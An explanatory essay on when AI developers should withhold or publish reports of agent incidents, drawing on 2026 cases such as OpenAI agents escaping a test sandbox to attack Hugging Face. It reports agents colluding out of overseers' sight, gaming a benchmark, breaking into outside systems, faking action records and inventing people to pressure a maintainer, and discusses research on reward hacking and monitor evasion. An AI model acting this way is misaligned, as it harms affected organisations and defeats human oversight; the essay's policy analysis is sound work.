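# When should reports of dangerous AI agent behavior be withheld from the public?

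## What is in a report of dangerous agent behavior, and who reads it?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal set by a person over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other software. It decides which files to open, which programs to run and what to try when something fails. Several times during testing in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organizations' computer systems. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the companies decided for themselves what to report, when and how, because no US federal law clearly required them to report at all.

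An incident report describes what an AI system did, how it was possible, whom it affected and what the developer changed afterwards. Whether a developer may withhold such a report from the public depends a good deal on what is in it and who would read it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an "incident" as an event that causes harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts this definition. A broader usage suits agents better because it also counts a serious action that nobody authorized, even if the damage is small or hard to measure. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

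Investigators also need different information when an incident involves an agent. With a simpler AI system, an incident may come down to one input and one bad output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent incident involves a series of reasoning steps, tool use and exchanges with other systems, and that the combination can go wrong even if each component works as designed. The main evidence is therefore the transcript, the full record of an agent's actions and outputs during one run. It often includes the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

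### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not know which model had driven the attack. It informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

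OpenAI didn't either. According to the technical report OpenAI published six weeks later, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, which was the same event OpenAI was investigating.

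On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must attack a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access, to contain them. The agents escaped the sandbox and, according to OpenAI's first account, attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

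Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more than that announcement, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report "for everyone" once its review was complete. In late July Hugging Face published a post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) put at 23 pages, and OpenAI added seven short points to its original post. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI described the incident further at the Black Hat security conference on August 5.

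Two long reports followed on August 26, one from OpenAI and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, working with the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR and Redwood acted as independent evaluators, outside bodies that examine a developer's models or incidents and report on them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the figures that most later accounts repeat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

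The agents assigned each other work and shared what they found. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task but joined anyway, while some refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plainer summary that accompanied the technical report, quotes one agent's reasoning about the attack: "clearly unethical. We won't."

METR also revised the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag that way, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. METR's account deserves more weight than the July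 version because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts. It could still be wrong, since METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which it found often unreliable, and OpenAI's technical report of the same day still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions.

The August accounts also put the start of these events earlier. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, during training, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this behavior late that month. On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to agents misusing the same internal service, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

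### Seven layers

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two companies' reports of the same incident. Each contained things that the other lacked. Hugging Face's post-mortem included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all prose, with no code and no copy of the prompt that had set the agents to work. It also left out the more alarming messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat.

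It helps to split a report into layers according to what a reader could do with each.

| Layer | What it contains | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The fact that an agent did something harmful or unauthorized | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16; OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21 |
| Severity | How far the agent got and how much damage it did | Agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories |
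| Affected parties | Whose systems, accounts or data the agent reached | OpenAI named Hugging Face, but called another service only "Organization 1" |
| Cause | Why the agent acted as it did and why safeguards failed | Apparently impossible tasks, very long runs, influence from other agents, and monitoring that did not cover the test |
| Repeatable technical detail | Weaknesses, commands and code that would let someone do it again | Hugging Face published some code; OpenAI described the weaknesses in prose |
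| Raw transcripts | Everything the agents wrote and did | METR and Redwood read about 1,300; the public saw excerpts |
| Model design | How the developer built and trained the model | OpenAI disclosed the model's approximate scale and some training aims, and held back other details |

Existing templates organize the material differently. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components for reports, beginning with the type of incident. Ezell and colleagues sort information into activity logs, documentation of the system, and facts about the tools an agent used. Those categories are sensible for an investigator deciding where to look, but less useful for deciding what to keep secret, because a single log can contain both a harmless timestamp and a working password.

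Severity is probably harder to interpret than it looks. The figures in the table describe how much the agents did to Hugging Face, but not how worried anyone should be about the next test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written in the days after OpenAI's admission, lists questions that outsiders could not yet answer: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how much these models differed from the ones that customers use. An escape from a badly built sandbox under heavy pressure to succeed is weaker evidence about a model's general tendencies than an escape from a strong one under mild instructions. So a reader who learns the severity without some of the cause can easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

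The most important distinction here is between the cause of the behavior and details that would let someone repeat it, and the two are often easy to separate. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Other developers can use this finding to remove broken tasks or teach agents to stop and report them, and it doesn't help an attacker. Separating the two is harder when a report explains why containment failed, because a full explanation has to describe the flaw the agents used. OpenAI's technical report describes such flaws and names the software, but the company had first disclosed them to the software's maker, JFrog, and worked with it to check the repairs.

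Raw transcripts are awkward to release because they contain all the other layers at once: names, credentials, methods that worked, methods that nearly worked, and long stretches of the model's own reasoning. They also contain the evidence about motive, without which nobody could have corrected the July account. A list of compromised servers would not have been enough. But transcripts are hard to analyze. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on its analysis. They are also an imperfect record. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of an action, though as far as METR could tell, they did so only in small tests. And a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its behavior, a limitation that Ezell and colleagues also note.

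Some details of the model's design helped explain the attack, though such details can look like trade secrets that interest mainly competitors. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI's review found that cheating and probing for weak points had become more common over the training runs that produced it. Without this information, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the behavior came from one odd prototype or from a training method that other companies also use.

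### Five readers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats who submits and receives reports as one dimension of a reporting system, separate from the type of incident and how far the harm has materialized. Reports of agent incidents have roughly five kinds of reader.

The affected party needs the report most urgently. Hugging Face had to know which credentials the agents held and what they had opened, and it had little immediate use for a theory of how the model had learned to cheat. Matching those credentials also helped OpenAI establish that its agents were the intruders. But when OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. OpenAI later apologized and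 conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Software makers such as JFrog are also affected parties, at least for flaws in their products, because they can fix them.

A regulator reads a report to check the developer's account, compare it with incidents at other companies and decide whether anyone else is in danger. A short notice may be enough to start that process but is rarely enough to complete it. When OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient. Arnold and Llerena add that a report's value depends on the action it leads to. If it goes to an agency with little authority or expertise, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. They want governments to pass information on to allies and vulnerable companies.

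Other developers run similar tests on similar models. METR mentions that agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards, so the lesson about isolating agents from one another applies to those companies too. These readers mostly need to know the cause, and enough about the test environment to recognize the same fault in their own. They are also OpenAI's competitors, and the model-design layer is worth more to them than to anyone else on this list.

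Vetted researchers are outsiders whom a developer or a government trusts with material that it won't publish. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Within a scope agreed with OpenAI, they saw unredacted transcripts, with nothing removed or paraphrased for publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they then published. Vetted researchers can check a company's account against the evidence, which the company's customers can't do.

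Anyone can read a public report, including attackers, but also journalists, voters, and specialists whom nobody would have thought to put on a list. Much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from such people, working only from public facts, and some of them worked for OpenAI and its rivals. Several of their questions were answered in August. There had been earlier warning signs, and OpenAI did not notice until about a week after the attack on Hugging Face peaked. The exact wording of the prompt had still not been published, although METR outlined the instructions.

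### A separate choice for each layer and each reader

Seven layers and five readers make thirty-five decisions, which "publish or withhold" describes poorly. In the Hugging Face case, the decisions differed by layer and by reader. JFrog learned about the flaws in its software before the public did. METR and Redwood got transcripts that no competitor has seen. The public learned that the incident had occurred, most of how severe it was, and much of what caused it. An argument for keeping one layer from one reader therefore has to be made again for every other combination. For example, someone who thinks OpenAI was right to keep raw transcripts off the internet can consistently think it should have told the public in July about the May warning signs.

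Ezell and colleagues, who study incident reporting, recommend that a report include a redacted version of the activity log, or only its non-sensitive parts, while the developer keeps the complete log for investigators who ask for it. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. The public advisories described what could happen but left out what an investigator would need to establish why the assistant complied or whether the repair was adequate. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise separate the evidence a company should record from the information it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for a court case.

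A reader can sometimes work out a withheld layer of a report from a disclosed one. A precise enough description of the damage may identify an unnamed victim, and an attacker who learns which software was involved knows where to start looking. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even publishing only combined statistics may not be safe, because a company could file carefully crafted reports of its own to isolate the details of a competitor's incident. Whoever decides whether to disclose one layer therefore has to consider what the same reader already knows from the others. The right decision also changes with time, since a flaw that is dangerous to describe when it is discovered may be harmless to describe once every user has installed the fix.

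## What harm can publishing a report do?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general worry behind this kind of secrecy in *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It catalogues such risks but leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of the same information.

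Several of his categories fit incident reports. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus or, in a report, a working password. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person may be able to work out the rest once shown that something is possible. In the Hugging Face case, the idea is that agents kept apart can make contact through a shared software service and divide up an attack. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an adversary has many possible ways of doing harm and discussion shows which ones are worth trying.

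On this account, almost any part of a report could be hazardous, even the bare fact that an incident occurred, so calling a report hazardous does little to settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom points out that concealing an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

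### Repeating the attack

The most familiar reason to withhold a report is that a reader could repeat the attack it describes before anyone fixes the weakness. Whether publication does more harm than good depends on what defenders can do with the same information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes this tradeoff for AI research, after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

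In their framework, an attacker gains from a publication only if he can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The same conditions apply to defenders, but their gain also depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on it, and how easily it spreads.

Publishing flaws in ordinary software does well by these standards. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing flaws in locks does badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering research does worse still, because the blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

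Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch the way they would a software flaw.

An incident report contains both kinds of weakness. The flaws in JFrog's software were ordinary, and most of the reason to hide such flaws ends once they are fixed. This is why security researchers customarily give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. The faults in how OpenAI ran its test take longer to correct, because another developer with the same faults would have to redesign its test environment or its monitoring, which no automatic update will do. But these faults are also much less useful to an outsider. Someone who wants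 to break into Hugging Face gains little from learning that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover a particular test.

On this theory, publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with the type of content. Finished code helps the least capable attackers, while a scientific insight helps those who are already good. That would favor describing the weaknesses in prose, as OpenAI did, over printing some code, as Hugging Face did.

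Capable agents probably weaken this distinction. OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox without published instructions, so an attacker with an equally capable model and no safeguards may not need the report. An attacker with a somewhat weaker model may need only a prose description, because the model can write the code. Publishing only prose while a flaw remains unfixed is therefore a less safe compromise than it looked in 2020.

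Shevlane and Dafoe reject an excuse that a company might give for publishing, that someone else will publish the method soon anyway, because every researcher could say the same. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

This reason for secrecy applies to technical details that would let someone repeat the behavior, and to the parts of the transcripts that contain them. It can also apply to any part of the explanation of the cause that describes an unfixed flaw. It gives little reason to withhold how severe the incident was, and no reason to hide that it occurred.

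### Helping rivals

A report could help another company build a stronger model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Bostrom calls the second kind of risk a competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor learns something that makes it stronger and so weakens one's own position. This harm falls on the company, and its customers may even benefit if a rival catches up.

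Publishing a training method that makes agents more capable could let developers who take fewer precautions build such agents. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers such cases, with negligent users in place of attackers. Bostrom makes the related point that a country already far ahead in weapons research may gain little by innovating faster, because its discoveries leak and everyone gets more destructive weapons sooner.

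How much a competitor could learn from an incident report is largely guesswork. OpenAI's disclosures about how it trained its prototype could give a competitor a method to try or a reason to avoid it. To copy the method, the competitor would also need the training tasks, the rewards and the amount of computing used, but outsiders can understand the incident without those details. Raw transcripts carry more risk because a competitor could use a better model's reasoning to train its own. Competitive harm is therefore a reason to withhold the finer details of model design and large sets of raw transcripts, but little else.

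### Entering the training data of later models

Developers train language models on text from the internet, and a published report becomes part of that text. A later model might learn from the report that AI systems cheat and break into things, and start behaving that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against what its developers intended.

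Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, as OpenAI's agents did when they produced flags without solving anything. The researchers had a model write two sets of fictional documents. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude constantly hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed the behavior without demonstrating it. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other, making three passes through it.

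In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a separate model, Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. One other model showed no increase. Attempts at a more blatant kind of cheating, rewriting the test that grades the model's code, rose from 0.02 to 0.09 percent but stayed very rare. The researchers then applied a realistic version of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that, the rise in test rewriting disappeared, as did the rise in deception, apart from a small remainder under one training method. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking persisted, though some may be noise.

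Hu and colleagues present their work as preliminary and name the volume of text as a key limitation. The documents about cheating came to about 150 million tokens. Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem would be roughly a ten-thousandth of that, although news coverage multiplies the amount of text about any large incident.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had written synthetic documents to match some of the scenarios, and used the rest to check whether the effect carried over.

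| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had little effect, and none outside the matched scenarios. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, though the researchers did get lasting increases when they added such text at other stages of training. The second row is more worrying for anyone who publishes, because it concerns text that people really wrote. But the filter also removed science fiction and general discussion of AI, so the drop doesn't show how much incident reports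 contribute. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up from March 2026, addressed part of that gap. It trained models about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, either the good or the bad ones, before the stage at which models learn to reason. On the original two-choice scenarios, the models still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On tests of agents, including covert rule-breaking and coding tasks that are impossible without cheating, their average scores were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on neither set. The model trained on documents about misbehavior did better on some tests, and OpenAI has no good explanation for that. The paper calls its results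 preliminary. It used only one kind of document and did not check whether the models recognized that they were being tested.

Some evidence still suggests that models can learn bad behavior from stories about AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. It hypothesizes that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had read about AI, much of it science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on stories of admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This improvement gives the hypothesis some support, but it doesn't show that stories of bad AI caused the blackmail.

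In one documented case, published transcripts also changed a commercial model. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, that an early version sometimes acted as if a fictional poultry company, Jones Foods, had helped train it and told it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Its training data had included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment on deceptive models, without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic largely removed the habit with further training and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behavior more broadly. But it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment, because the model had in effect been trained on them. The company now adds canary strings, distinctive markers that a filter can recognize, to the transcripts it releases.

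That spoiled test seems a more solid harm than imitation. A related harm is that a model could learn from a report how its overseers work. Tice and colleagues otherwise favor adding good examples over filtering out bad ones, but they make an exception for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. OpenAI's agents already acted on a guess about an automated scorer, and a detailed account of which monitors exist and what they miss would give later agents more reliable information.

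The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* uses the 2025 experiment to argue for keeping quiet about threats, but only those that are highly novel, non-obvious or particularly catastrophic. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might go wrong, disagrees. It argues that one more text makes little difference, that later training affects a model more than the text it first learns from, and that developers should clean their training data if the effect proves serious. Incident reports often describe a specific, named model, and a footnote in the same piece relays one expert's view that such text is a greater concern because a later model might identify with the one described.

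Filtering still looks like the better remedy. People can still read the report, and the developer whose model the text would harm can remove it from the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes such filtering and warns that it may reduce a model's general ability somewhat. A canary string also works only if other developers look for it, and news articles about the incident won't contain it. This reason for withholding still applies to large releases of raw transcripts and precise descriptions of monitoring. A few pages on what happened and why would add almost nothing to the text models are already trained on.

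### Exposing victims and users

A report can hurt people who had no part in causing the incident. If it names a breached organization, other attackers learn where a weakness may still be open. A transcript can contain anything the agent opened, which in the Hugging Face case included private code. If the agent was working for a customer, the transcript would also contain the customer's files and instructions.

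Anonymity protects the victim, so the victim can waive it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in itself, so OpenAI could not have protected it by leaving out its name. "Organization 1" may have preferred to stay anonymous. Consent is harder to get when the affected organization holds information about other people, as a health insurer does, because those people cannot all be asked and may not know that the organization had their data.

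Protecting victims' privacy is a reason to withhold some details about the affected parties and parts of the transcripts. Removing names and personal data is usually enough, and the report can still say how many victims there were and what kinds of organizations they were. A developer that withholds this information too is concealing the scale of the incident, which protects the developer more than the victims.

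### Making investigators less candid

Investigators who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read every sentence have good reason not to write down a guess about who was at fault. They may also avoid a question if they would have to publish the answer. If so, forced publication leads to a worse investigation and worse repairs, which harms the public. The public therefore shares the private interest in withholding at least drafts and interviews.

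OpenAI's technical report matches the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence that fear affected the investigation itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. But a company that had investigated with complete candor and then polished the result for the press would have published much the same document.

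The argument justifies keeping the investigation and early speculation about fault confidential, but not the findings. A company that has established the cause can publish it without revealing what each engineer said in an interview. Fear of bad press can also push a company to investigate more thoroughly if it expects outsiders to find the truth anyway.

### When the company's interest passes for the public's

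When a company withholds unfixed flaws or victims' personal data, it protects people outside the company. Withholding training details mainly protects its market position, and withholding its own mistakes protects its reputation and legal defense. Readers who see only a redacted paragraph can't tell which of these reasons applies. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, dangerous or not, though METR could disclose whether it had done so.

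METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack quoted the agents' reasoning at some length. OpenAI could have redacted those quotations but let them stand. Its own report on the attack, also published in August, left out nearly all such material. Danger to the public therefore can't explain why OpenAI omitted the passages that METR printed, though editorial caution or embarrassment might.

The monitoring failures are a clearer case of embarrassment. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) stressed that OpenAI had missed multiple chances to spot the activity, going back to late May. That date is useless to a hacker but embarrassing for OpenAI. Removing the developer's name would remove most of the embarrassment, but it would not make an exposed password any less dangerous.

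Withholding part of a report can protect both security and the company's reputation. An explanation of why the monitoring failed, for example, could help a later intruder or model evade detection, and it also shows that the company was careless. The company can honestly cite security for withholding the explanation until it fixes the flaw. After that, the security reason is mostly gone but the reputational one is as strong as before, and usually only the company knows when the flaw was fixed.

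## What is lost when a report is withheld?

Affected organizations, other developers and regulators can all use an incident report to prevent further harm. But they could in principle receive the report privately, so evidence that sharing it helps isn't necessarily evidence for publishing it. The events of 2026 offer a rough test of both sharing and publishing, if they are put in the right order.

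### Who went looking, and why

According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For Anthropic, the link between the attack and these discoveries is well documented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search the company began on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open.

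In the most serious incident, the model Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27. The two it was able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. They learned of them because OpenAI had announced a break-in elsewhere, which is probably the best evidence from 2026 for public disclosure.

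OpenAI's announcement was also short. Hugging Face's detailed technical timeline came out on July 28, according to a log of such cases kept by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). By then Anthropic had already found its own incidents. To find them, it had needed to know only that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet and attacked someone.

OpenAI could have warned Anthropic privately, but a private warning reaches only the people the sender thinks of, and a developer doesn't always know whom its agents have affected. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been using public wikis as a message board since May. SecurityWeek reported that the agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits on one site and adapted their style when moderators deleted their posts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for similar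 activity. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered an incident through its general security monitoring, not because of the Hugging Face disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behavior to between July 25 and 28, after OpenAI's announcement. On July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence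 of real-world harm.

This case shows a limit of public warnings. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI was running agents with open internet access, with the developers' cyber filters off and no monitoring built to watch the test. It later admitted that it had not revisited the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI had had little time to react, and OpenAI's announcement was about a sandbox escape, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. By July 24 Anthropic had a more relevant warning to give, because it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when a test left it connected. Anthropic describes notifying Irregular and the affected organizations before it published on July 30, but does not mention notifying anyone else who was testing the model. A private message to AISI might have stopped its runs.

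Three more announcements were largely not separate discoveries. Meta and OpenAI disclosed on August 5 that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests, and Google confirmed the same about its Gemini models in September. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all of these disclosures to one problem in one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, so a single customer could easily miss them or mistake them for a quirk of its own model.

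Counting these as independent failures at four companies would therefore exaggerate how often agents break out, and someone who read only one company's report would not learn that the companies shared a supplier. A public disclosure seems to have started the chain of discoveries, but the dates suggest that much of the information then spread through private messages. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Google learned of its own cases at the end of that month.

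Policymakers rely on public reports to follow trends in AI incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database into standard categories. If companies withhold most incidents, a rise in the number of reports may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

A detailed record also lets a developer turn an incident into a test. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran two newer models through it. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning. They took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Other developers can build such a test for their own models only if they know fairly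 precisely what happened. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the original run, and held back other transcripts to protect the affected organizations.

### What the delays cost

| Case | Agents acted | Developer or tester knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| AISI, 19 actions | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 5 |
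| Google, three companies | May | End of July | September 18 |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | By September 24 |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI's website | October | October | November |

Google took about seven weeks to acknowledge that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, as Willison recounts. Gemini guessed passwords until it got in to one, and found working credentials for the other two in a public code repository. The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) that Google had decided the break-ins did not require public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time once it determined that the target was real. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*,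 the model also took no information.

The silence may have done the three companies little harm. Irregular had fixed the fault before July 30 and made sure the affected parties heard about it. Other developers and researchers lost more. Anthropic had published a comparison of how its three models behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were too few to draw conclusions from. Google had three more cases that bore on this question, and they were encouraging. Irregular also held back its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, so one silent customer could delay an explanation that other testing firms needed.

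The Medicare delay was worse because the affected party didn't know about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had documented the breach by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Staff first saw the message in the agency's public inbox about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15.

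According to OpenAI's email, the flaw let its model run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the government was unaware of. OpenAI could tell from its logs what its own agent had done there, but not whether anyone else had found the same way in.

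None of the reasons for secrecy justifies this month of delay, because telling Services Australia would have exposed nobody. The case is therefore strong evidence for prompt private notice but little evidence for or against publication. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Delaying a notice to control the story may leave a company with less control over it.

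### When both sides published

Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI agents, had a smaller incident in October and handled it very differently. It gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that were not there. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into a database and posed as Epoch employees, using real names and job titles. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

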